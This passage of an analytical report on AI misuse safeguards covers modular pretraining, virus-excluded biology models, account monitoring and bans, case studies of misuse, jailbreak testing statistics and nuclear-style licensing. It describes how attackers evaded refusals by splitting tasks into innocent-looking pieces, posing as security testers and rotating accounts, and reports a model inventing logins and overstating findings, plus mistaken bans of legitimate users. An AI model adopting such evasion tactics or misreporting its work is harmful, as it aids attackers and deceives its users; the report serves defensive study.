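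This method works better than filtering when some documents are not labelled correctly. Once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise in biology, training on an unlabelled biology article also changes mostly that part, whereas a filter that misses the article lets the whole model learn from it. The method needed about 6% more computing to reach the same level of general knowledge.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, kept the removable parts so that a developer could switch them on for some users. They gave one model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. With the modules on or off, the model closely matched five models trained separately on filtered data, but it needed one training run instead of five. The four modules can be combined in 16 ways, so a developer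 could give a hospital the virology module and a bank the cybersecurity module.

They then removed half of the labels to imitate careless sorting. On the subjects it was supposed to lack, the modular model did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. The filtered model matched an ordinary model that had completed 85%, so it had hardly lost anything. Even the modular model was far from lacking the knowledge entirely, although much of its performance probably reflects general skill with language.

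The results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but leading models are probably far larger. Roland and colleagues do not know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. They also warn that heavily overlapping subjects may be impossible to separate cleanly.

Developers may not have to train a new model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks called experts. The method trains new hazardous knowledge into a few designated experts. It switches those experts off while training the others on general text, so that any hazardous knowledge the others already hold decays.

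Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable module shrinks the source term only in copies without that module. A developer that deletes the virology module before publishing the weights releases a model with much less knowledge of virology. If the developer keeps the module on its servers for approved customers, a thief who takes the full set of weights gets that module too.

### Narrow models and the viruses left out of them

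Building a model for a single field is the oldest way to limit what it can do. A protein language model predicts chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot predicts words. It was trained on no text, so no jailbreak can make it write a ransom note or break into a network.

This narrowness gives no protection if the field itself is hazardous. A model that helps to design a protein for a medicine may also help to design one for a virus. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that specialised biological models are smaller than leading general ones, so they are easier to train, share and modify. Their developers also typically publish the weights.

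Some makers have therefore left viruses out of the training data. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on 9.3 trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA, from across all forms of life. As Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, its makers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model predicted the genomes of those viruses poorly. Its scores correlated with how well mutated proteins from bacteria and people worked in laboratory tests, but not with how well those from human viruses did. The exclusion also hinders legitimate research, since a scientist studying a wheat virus loses the same help as one studying a human virus.

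The open version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, has a similar gap. Its makers removed data on viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins, according to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. They also filtered harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. In published tests cited by Maiwald and colleagues, the model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly changed for other proteins.

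Maiwald and colleagues ran a more controlled test by training the same protein model at several sizes, with and without viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins improved 99% as much as the others at predicting mutations in nonviral proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, so the average overstates the loss for the rest.

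Later studies, including one by Maiwald and colleagues and *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), found that such exclusions are not durable once the weights are public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that the exclusions slow or deter misuse but do not block it.

Most biological design tools have no exclusions to undo. The Evo models are among only a handful that do, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. For some tools, excluding viral data would defeat the purpose. *Protein Set Transformer*, for example, describes a model for studying viruses that was trained on viral genomes. The model's makers judged the danger low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. That reason is sensible, but they were assessing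 their own model, and the low percentage does not prove that the model is weak on human viruses.

### General reasoning as a substitute

The viral shell test that led Anthropic to widen its biology restrictions in June 2026 also suggests that leaving dangerous knowledge out of a specialised model may protect less than it used to. Mythos 5 beat the protein language models in that test by reasoning about the biology. It could not have memorised the answers, because the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had not published the properties of the altered viruses it had developed.

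The result shows that someone with a capable general model may not need a specialised one, and leaving viruses out of the specialised model's training data does not change that. It does not show that Mythos 5 could design a dangerous virus, because shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. It also does not show that reasoning can replace every missing fact, because Mythos 5 was probably trained on a good deal of text about these viruses. The two kinds of model can also work together. In another Anthropic study, Mythos 5 chose and ran protein design tools by itself and did at least as well as skilled people.

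The filtering experiments are more encouraging, but they used models that can barely reason. Maiwald and colleagues found that when they left a family of viruses out of the training data, their protein models did not make up for it by learning from the other families. A model that works through a problem step by step might fill that gap using general chemistry and biology.

The best available comparison for reasoning models is discouraging. OpenAI reduced the amount of biology in the training data of gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares it with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but did not have the same cuts. OpenAI expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict. The cuts may have been too small, or the model may have compensated for them, and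 the comparison cannot establish which.

A list of deleted documents is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, and outsiders often cannot see that list. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that private and state-controlled datasets leave outsiders unsure what a biological model can do. A developer who wants credit for a smaller source term would have to test the finished model with access to the papers and tools that a real user could find.

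## Monitoring use and cutting off abusers

Classifiers miss some harmful requests, and thieves use accounts that honest customers have verified. To deal with misuse that gets past its other barriers, a provider monitors how customers use a model, searches the records for signs of abuse and closes the accounts responsible. Anthropic relies on monitoring for Fable 5. It doubts that anyone can prevent every universal jailbreak, so it tries to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch an attacker before the damage spreads.

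Nuclear operators and governments also plan for radioactive material escaping. After an accident, fixed instruments and teams with portable detectors measure the radiation around the plant. Officials use the readings to decide who should stay indoors, leave the area, take iodine tablets or stop drinking local milk. These measures reduce how much radioactive iodine people absorb, but not how much leaves the containment. They also need to happen quickly. The tablets, which fill the thyroid with harmless iodine, work best if people take them shortly before the radioactive cloud arrives or very soon afterwards.

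An AI provider can stop further output to an attacker by closing the account, and emergency planners have no comparable power. But the attacker keeps whatever the model has already produced or stolen, such as passwords or a hidden way back into a company's network. At that point the provider can only warn the victim, which is the closest it can come to an evacuation order. The victim can then change the passwords and search for the intruder.

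### From a log to a ban

To monitor use, a provider first logs prompts and responses, along with each account's payment card, network address and similar details. A provider that doesn't store conversations can still run classifiers on each request as it arrives, but it cannot go back and look for patterns it missed.

Automated systems then flag suspicious conversations or accounts. Because harmful use is rare, most flags are likely to be false alarms, just as most classifier blocks are.

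Next, investigators look for other accounts connected to the flagged one, perhaps through a shared network address or identical wording in the prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a person in rural Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news and rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. It also describes two linked Iranian surveillance units that used 16 accounts. Distillation campaigns can use far more. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports one against OpenAI that used more than 15,000.

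People usually review the serious cases to decide whether the customer broke the rules and how dangerous the activity is. This can mean working out whether a "test" network belongs to a real company. The provider can then ban the accounts or take a milder step. Anthropic sometimes makes a suspicious user prove their identity, and bans the account if they fail. The provider may also warn victims, other companies and the authorities, and retrain its classifiers to recognise the same behaviour.

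Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Nobody knows how many similar accounts it missed, so the count is little help in estimating what share of abusers the company catches.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-documented case is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

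The operators built a framework that connected Claude to ordinary security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. After a person entered a target, the framework divided the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate on their own and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

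Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tried stolen logins. People mainly approved the important steps, such as going from scouting to attacking, or choosing which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

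The operation's disguise worked on individual requests, but the persistent, high volume of requests eventually exposed it. At its peak, it sent thousands of requests at several per second, far faster than anyone could type.

Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude heavily to sort through the data.

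By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. In one database theft, Claude extracted password records, created a hidden account so the group could get back in, downloaded the data and sorted it by intelligence value. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams for longer-term spying. Banning the Claude accounts would not have removed those teams.

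The model's mistakes also slowed the attackers. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented logins that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything. With a more reliable model, they could have done more in the same time.

Anthropic does not say when the campaign began. The ten days are the length of the investigation, so the time between the first harmful request and the first ban is unknown.

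### Rate multiplied by time

That missing interval matters because of a simple relationship:

harm before cut-off = rate of harmful work × time to detection

Time to detection here runs from the first harmful act until the provider closes the account, including any time a warning waits for review. Suppose a small team of human hackers breaks into one organisation every ten days, while an automated operation breaks into one every three hours. At these steady rates, the number of break-ins before the cut-off is as follows.

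| Time to detection | Slow, human-led operation | Fast, automated operation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 day | 0.1 | 8 |
| 10 days | 1 | 80 |
| 30 days | 3 | 240 |

To limit either operation to a single break-in, the provider must catch the human team within ten days and the automated one within three hours. A review team that works office hours could catch the human team in time but would often miss the three-hour deadline.

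The three-hour figure comes from a case in 2026, when Anthropic disrupted several groups of criminals that it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. In one break-in, the criminals went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, they copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. At an even pace, they would have copied about 1,500 sets before a provider that took a day to respond could stop them. For about three weeks, they also used an AI key stolen from one victim to attack others.

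Few attackers could keep up one break-in every three hours for a month, because most targets resist. A French-speaking activist whom Anthropic investigated last spring ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys. The activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. That is about one every two days, much slower than the fast operation in the table but five times as fast as the human team there. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions.

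Fast operations are also easier to notice, which partly offsets the danger of their speed. If the provider catches the fast operation in the table after one day and the slow one after 80 days, each will have broken into eight organisations. An attacker who sends a few dozen requests a day may therefore do as much damage as a fast one.

A ban ends the harm only if the attacker doesn't come back. If a provider takes one day to catch each account, an attacker who uses 29 accounts one after another gets 29 days of use. Investigators therefore try to find all of an attacker's accounts before the attacker moves on. For the same reason, resellers who replace banned accounts greatly weaken this restriction.

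Published cases probably make detection look better than it is, because providers can report only the operations they found. Dates are also often vague. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, the earliest activity dates from the first week of July, but that interval includes time spent investigating and writing the announcement, so it doesn't show how long detection took.

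### What a provider cannot see

Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts worked for the Chinese spies, and others have copied the method. An Iranian user whom Anthropic banned had spread the work over free accounts in 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests, but refused less consistently when the user broke the same projects into ordinary web-development jobs over several smaller sessions. The results included fake login pages and software that recorded what people typed.

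Similarly, a group in northern Yemen developing guidance software for rockets and missiles hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed the aim. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests, and the group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude what had gone wrong.

Better linking would help with both cases, since all the pieces were in one company's records. It helps much less when an operation uses several companies, because each provider sees only its own part. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities on dating apps, which talked with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The studio used a second provider's model to suggest replies for paid human workers, and a third model to make profile pictures. The instructions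 to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise found a Chinese influence operator using more than one AI model.

Zero data retention agreements, which exempt some customers from logging, also limit what a provider can see. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier, which worked without stored records, blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of scientists in countries where it does not sell its models, and that used a zero-retention service to hide what they wrote. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator was back within days, and the scientists kept reaching Claude through partners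 with zero-retention agreements.

Finally, a provider cannot monitor what happens on someone else's computers. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant stopped further development with Claude but did not shut the system down. Some users avoid monitoring from the start by running models on their own machines. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises using open-weight models this way. The two groups of accounts that OpenAI banned in that case had used ChatGPT anyway, and OpenAI could not tell why.

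### Thirty days of records

Anthropic ended zero data retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. It now keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days by default, then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the rule to the later Fable and Mythos models, including when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

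The cases above support that reason. Reading a month of the Yemeni group's requests reveals a missile programme that would not be apparent from a single programming question. The activist's campaign also lasted about a month. But if Anthropic first notices a slower attacker on the sixtieth day, it will already have deleted the records from the first 30 days.

The objection is that almost everyone whose data Anthropic keeps has done nothing wrong. Automated systems do the first review, and Anthropic promised at launch that it would log every time an employee looked at the data and would not train models on it. But a bank's or law firm's prompts can contain its clients' secrets. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial, healthcare and legal firms could not adopt the models because storing the data conflicted with their privacy obligations.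 Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models.

On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it was testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests without OpenAI keeping the customer's data. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. The Stack reported that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said the next day that Anthropic was developing its own version with more than 100 customers. This was the plan behind Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which leaves the records on computers the customer controls.

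The 30-day rule was still the default in November, so CX Today's headline is overstated. Anthropic had made an exception for eligible businesses, which may use the Fable models without retention for their own internal work until the new system is ready. The classifiers still check these businesses' requests, and Anthropic can withdraw the exception if it finds misuse.

Both companies' designs probably make investigations harder. A reviewer who receives only a warning signal cannot read the conversation behind it, so will struggle to tell a spy from a security tester or to notice that two customers' warnings belong to the same campaign.

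### Bans by mistake

A false positive does more harm in monitoring than in classification. A user who is banned by mistake loses the whole account, including work unrelated to the suspicion, whereas a classifier's mistake sends one answer to a weaker model.

In autumn 2026, some people who were taking apart their own gadgets reported being banned from AI services. A tool called Reverse Engineer Anything had made it easy to have an AI agent extract and read the software inside a device. Owners used it to remove advertising from smart televisions and to revive products their makers had abandoned. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), which draws on reporting by 404 Media, describes the bans and warnings that followed. On 12 October, a user reported losing a four-year-old OpenAI account after trying the tool with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 23 October,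 another user, who had been working on Samsung televisions, reported a ban that cost about $500 and denied ever looking for security flaws. A third received a "Cyber Abuse" warning after asking for a security review of their own code.

Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, replied on 26 October that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and resulted from "difficult decision boundaries". He said OpenAI does not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and that a fix was coming. OpenAI has not said how many people it banned or whether it will restore their accounts. Claude Code users reported refusals over the same period, but no bans.

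The explanation is plausible, because stopping a television from reporting what its owner watches begins with the same steps as hacking into other people's televisions.

Mistakes like these also reduce how much AI use providers can monitor. Matt Brown, a security researcher who examines household devices, told 404 Media that he is buying hardware to run models himself because the companies' rules change without warning. He has already used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to find hidden commands in a gas monitor. Brown's work is legitimate, but if a criminal also switched to running models on his own hardware, no provider would have a record of what he did with them.

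### Telling other companies and the police

Providers share tips and technical clues, such as network addresses and the names of fake accounts. OpenAI warned Anthropic about someone in Kenya who had returned to its service after a ban, and Anthropic then found the same kind of activity on Claude, in batches of 50 political posts written to look like the views of ordinary citizens. Anthropic told other AI companies about the dating-app studio's use of their models, and gave Apple and Google details of how the apps had evaded their reviews. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp. This sharing is the best available defense against operations that use several providers, although it usually starts only after one company has noticed something suspicious.

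Anthropic also gives intelligence to governments, and it published many of the technical clues from its 2026 cases so that anyone can search for them. But it generally says it shares information "where appropriate", so the company judges what the authorities and the victims need to know.

A case in Canada shows how much can depend on that judgement. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that an automated system had flagged the account and human reviewers had examined it (O'Leary, 2026). They found a breach of the rules but no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for calling the police. The attacker had also opened a second account,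 which OpenAI found only after the police released the attacker's name.

Logging, flagging, review and suspension all worked on the first account, but OpenAI did not alert the police. The broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for this. The company has since relaxed its criteria so that reviewers can refer someone to the police even if that person has not discussed a target, a method and a time. O'Leary writes that the company would report the same account today. OpenAI has also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. Under the looser criteria, the police will probably also receive more reports about people who never meant to hurt anyone.

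## Testing how tight the restrictions are, and whether a licence could rest on them

To test a reactor's containment, the operator pumps the building full of air and measures how fast it leaks out. Passing this test is a condition of the operating licence, and NRC's *Appendix J to Part 50* (2011) describes the method. AI developers also test their safeguards, some very thoroughly, but no test yet produces a figure that a regulator could use in the same way.

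### How a containment passes its leak test

The licence sets a maximum leak rate, La, which is the share of the air, by weight, that may escape in 24 hours at the highest pressure the designers calculate for an accident. Engineers work it out from the dose limits in Part 100. *Regulatory Effectiveness Assessment of Option B of Appendix J* (Kauffman, 2002) gives typical values of 0.1% a day for pressurised-water reactors and 1% for boiling-water reactors.

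The main test covers the whole building. Operators close the valves in the normal way, without tightening them afterwards, and make no repairs between the initial inspection and the test, so that the building is in roughly the state it would be in at the start of an accident. The pressure settles for about four hours before the measurement, which commonly takes a day. A second measurement checks the first, and the two must agree to within 25% of La. To pass, the building must leak less than 75% of La. Smaller tests pressurise individual seals, hatches and valves, whose combined leakage must be under 60% of La.

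The original schedule required three whole-building tests every ten years, and tests of most seals and valves at least every two years. If a building fails, the NRC must review and approve the schedule for later tests. After two failures in a row, the operator must test at every refuelling, or about every 18 months, until the building passes two tests in a row. Since 1995, plants with good records have been able to test less often, and whole-building tests can now be up to 15 years apart. A building that fails must also be fixed. One plant's licence terms, published by the NRC, require the operator to reduce leakage to 75% of La before the reactor returns to any state that relies on the containment.

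Kauffman cites an estimate of about $1.89 million for each whole-building test, including replacement electricity for the three to five days it usually takes. These tests rarely found a serious leak, because the smaller tests had nearly always found it already. The studies that Kauffman reviews also found that allowing 10 to 100 times as much leakage would only slightly increase the public's overall risk. Most of that risk comes from accidents in which the containment breaks or radioactive material bypasses it. So even for reactors, the leak test accurately measures only a small part of the danger, and the licence depends on other evidence that the structure will hold.

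### What testers do to an AI model

Developers test AI safeguards by running automated attackers, paying outsiders who report weaknesses (bug bounties), and hiring specialists to attack the system (red teams). Government institutes and independent companies also run their own tests.

Claude Fable 5 went through most of these tests before its release in June 2026. In one internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could go back and try again whenever the classifiers blocked it. The tasks were mostly simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server. An outside partner tried single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. The external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Hired red teams also found none that worked on long tasks by AI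 agents.

AISI did better, making progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing, as Anthropic acknowledged at launch. At the end of June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet completed one. According to Anthropic, the American testing centre, CAISI, judged the safeguards favourably, but the verdict came without a number. A regulator could not tell from it how many hours CAISI spent, what its testers tried or how close they got.

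For other models, the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. AISI still found a way past every system it tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that AISI's red team had recently broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips.

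These times vary widely by subject and company. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, gives about 30 minutes for one provider's latest model and about five hours for another's. Some types of request take only about ten minutes, because companies have concentrated on protecting a few of the most dangerous subjects. A single time for a whole model would hide this variation between subjects. AISI's December tests on the Zero Energy range don't measure how well the safeguards hold, because the testers had switched them off.

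Expert hours may also become a poor measure of the effort needed to break a model's safeguards. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching for jailbreaks, an attacker's computing budget may matter more than the number of skilled people.

Independent testers get very different results from different models. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) of Scale AI report on 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a harmful answer to 44% of them. Every leading closed model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%, which could still mean as many as 18 harmful answers each. The researchers also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, because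 otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Different testers' results are hard to compare. Appendix J names a national standard for how to carry out the main leak test, but AI testers have no comparable standard. Jailbreak benchmarks differ in what they count as harmful, how they build their attacks, which systems they test and how they score the answers, according to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). The most widely used ones also publish their prompts, so a developer could train its model to pass them without making it much safer against other attacks.

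### What 1,000 clean hours prove

Suppose that in every hour of testing there is the same small chance, p, of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance of finding none in n hours is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A clean result is consistent with many values of p. The usual upper bound is the value at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

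For the 1,000 hours of the Fable 5 bug bounty, the upper bound is 3/1,000 per hour, or one universal jailbreak per 333 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot rule out any rate below that bound with 95% confidence.

Suppose attackers spend 100,000 hours on the same model, about a year of full-time work for 50 people. The table shows the upper bound on how many universal jailbreaks they might find after clean tests of different lengths.

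| Clean hours of testing | Upper bound on the rate | Finds in 100,000 hours, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | one per 33 hours | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | one per 333 hours | 300 |
| 10,000 | one per 3,333 hours | 30 |
| 100,000 | one per 33,333 hours | 3 |
| 5.8 million | one per 1.9 million hours | 0.05 |

The first universal jailbreak found matters most, because attackers can share it. A safeguard 100 times better than the bound for Fable 5 would yield one universal jailbreak per 33,333 hours. It would pass a 1,000-hour test 97% of the time, but attackers with 100,000 hours would still have a 95% chance of breaking it.

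A developer would need about 5.8 million hours of testing without a find to be 95% confident that those attackers had no more than a 5% chance of success. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost nearly $1.2 billion and occupy 2,900 testers for a year. The price of one whole-building containment test would buy 9,450 hours. If those hours also produced no finds, the 95% upper bound on the attackers' expected number of finds would be about 32. Automated testing would be much cheaper, but attackers can automate their search too.

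All of this assumes a constant rate, but in real searches the rate changes. Testers run out of easy ideas, which lowers it, but they also learn how the classifiers behave and build on partial successes, which raises it. Fifty people who each spend 20 hours on a model put in 1,000 hours in total, but perhaps none of them will get as far as one expert would in a month.

The calculation also assumes that testers resemble attackers. AISI's quick progress on Fable 5 suggests that a skilled team with good tools may have a much higher success rate than the average bounty hunter. One success in six hours on the ChatGPT model would imply a rate about 55 times the upper bound from the Fable bounty, though a single success is weak evidence and the models differ. A criminal group might be less skilled than AISI but would have far more time and no reason to report what it found.

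A test result also applies only while the tested system stays the same. A containment building changes slowly, and Appendix J requires a new test of any part affected by a major modification. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cyber classifier within weeks of its release and the biology classifier in August. Each change may have closed some gaps and opened others, so the 1,000 hours of testing strictly apply only to the version that the bounty hunters attacked.

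Finally, the bounty's main result concerned universal jailbreaks. The Amazon bypass that led to the June export controls was narrow, so a report of no universal jailbreaks could be accurate even though that bypass existed.

### Why a block rate needs a number of attempts

Developers often describe a safeguard by the share of attacks it blocks, such as the 99% that Anthropic gave for its new classifier against Amazon's technique. A regulator cannot estimate harm from that percentage alone, because harm also depends on the number of attempts. A barrier that blocks 99% of 1,000 attempts lets 10 through, while one that blocks 99.9% of a million lets 1,000 through.

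Unlike a reactor analyst, an AI developer has no fixed total to multiply by, because the number of attempts depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how easily they can try again. A weak safeguard probably attracts more attempts.

Gray Swan, a security company, at least defines its percentages. In its benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse, they give the chance that an attacker breaks the safeguards in one attempt. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance for chemical misuse at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Gemini. Astra is clearly better protected, but someone whose account stays open could make 50 attempts in an afternoon, so its protection depends a good deal on how quickly OpenAI notices repeated attempts.

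Cost is a more useful measure because it accounts for repeated attempts. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, estimated how much an attacker would need to spend to find a universal jailbreak. Its researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak tricks and 500 that experts put together, covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood these attacks, but an attacker could get past those on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300.

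If no attempt broke a model, FAR.AI gives only a minimum cost for breaking it, calculated from the number of failures. By the rule of three, 1,000 failed random attempts would put the average cost of a success at at least about 333 times the cost of one attempt. That figure would be too high if many of the attempts were variations on the same trick, since they would tend to fail together. FAR.AI's full report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), corrects for such duplicates. The minimum still covers only tricks from FAR.AI's own collection, so someone who invents a new one might pay much less.

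### Grading the leaks that people find

Since testers will keep finding jailbreaks, developers and governments need to agree on which ones are serious. They had no common scale in June. Anthropic then began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, and in July it published an early version that scores cyber jailbreaks on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
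|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output speeds up even experts considerably |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | Anyone can find it online |

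The scores add up to a level between 0 and 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is zero whatever the other scores. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could have found it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate level 0. By this reasoning, the Amazon bypass would also score at or near zero for capability gain, because several weaker models could do what Fable 5 did.

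That is a sensible way to prioritise reports, but it makes the scale unsuitable as a limit on harm. As open-weight models improve, the same jailbreak on the same closed model drops to a lower level, even if attacks on the public are increasing. The scale also grades only reported jailbreaks, whereas a containment test measures leakage through cracks nobody has found.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading AI developers, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens it to CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale that security teams use for software flaws. The Forum's system covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, much as Anthropic's draft does.

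Even with a shared severity scale, someone has to decide who applies it. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and has reported jailbreaks to many developers, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is, choose their own deadlines for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. The think tank CNAS (2026) wants the US government to collect reports of jailbreaks in one place, judge their severity and decide on a proportionate response. An outside judge would make the grades more credible, because a developer saves money and embarrassment by giving jailbreaks of its own model low grades.

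### The argument over licences

Proposals to license advanced AI came before any of these tests. Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that companies' own rules would probably not be enough, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and spread quickly after release. They proposed safety standards, a duty to give regulators information, and a means of enforcement, possibly including licences to deploy the most capable models. They noted that governments already license airlines, power generation, drug manufacture and banking.

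Salvador went further in *Certified Safe* (2024), proposing that the largest AI projects need a regulator's approval before large-scale training and again before deployment. The proposal is based on the approval of medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show by experiment that a product is safe before selling it. Salvador wrote that the main difficulties included specifying what counts as ready for deployment and running experiments that reliably show it, and neither has been solved.

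The June dispute over Fable 5 is the best argument for a licence. A licence could have specified in advance which jailbreaks would require a fix, how soon, and which would justify suspending the model. It could also hold every developer to the same minimum standard. FAR.AI's results suggest that such a standard is badly needed, since careful work on Fable 5 does little good if an attacker can break a competitor's model for under $300.

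The case against certifying a fixed leak rate is also strong. The clean tests needed to justify a useful bound would take far too long, and developers change their classifiers faster than anyone could repeat the tests. Even an accurate rate would go out of date when someone published a new technique. Nobody knows how many attempts people make or the most harm one success could do, so the rate could not be converted into anything like the radiation dose at a reactor's site boundary.

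These objections rule out a licence that guarantees harm will stay below a stated level, but not every kind of licence. A regulator could require that a red team of known skill, with full access to the latest attack tools, find no universal jailbreak in 200 hours. By the rule of three, passing this test would put an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 67 hours on that team's rate of finding them. That is a modest assurance, but the test would exclude models that can be jailbroken in 30 minutes. The regulator could make the pass expire after a year or after any major change to the safeguards, and require more frequent tests after a failure, as Appendix J does.

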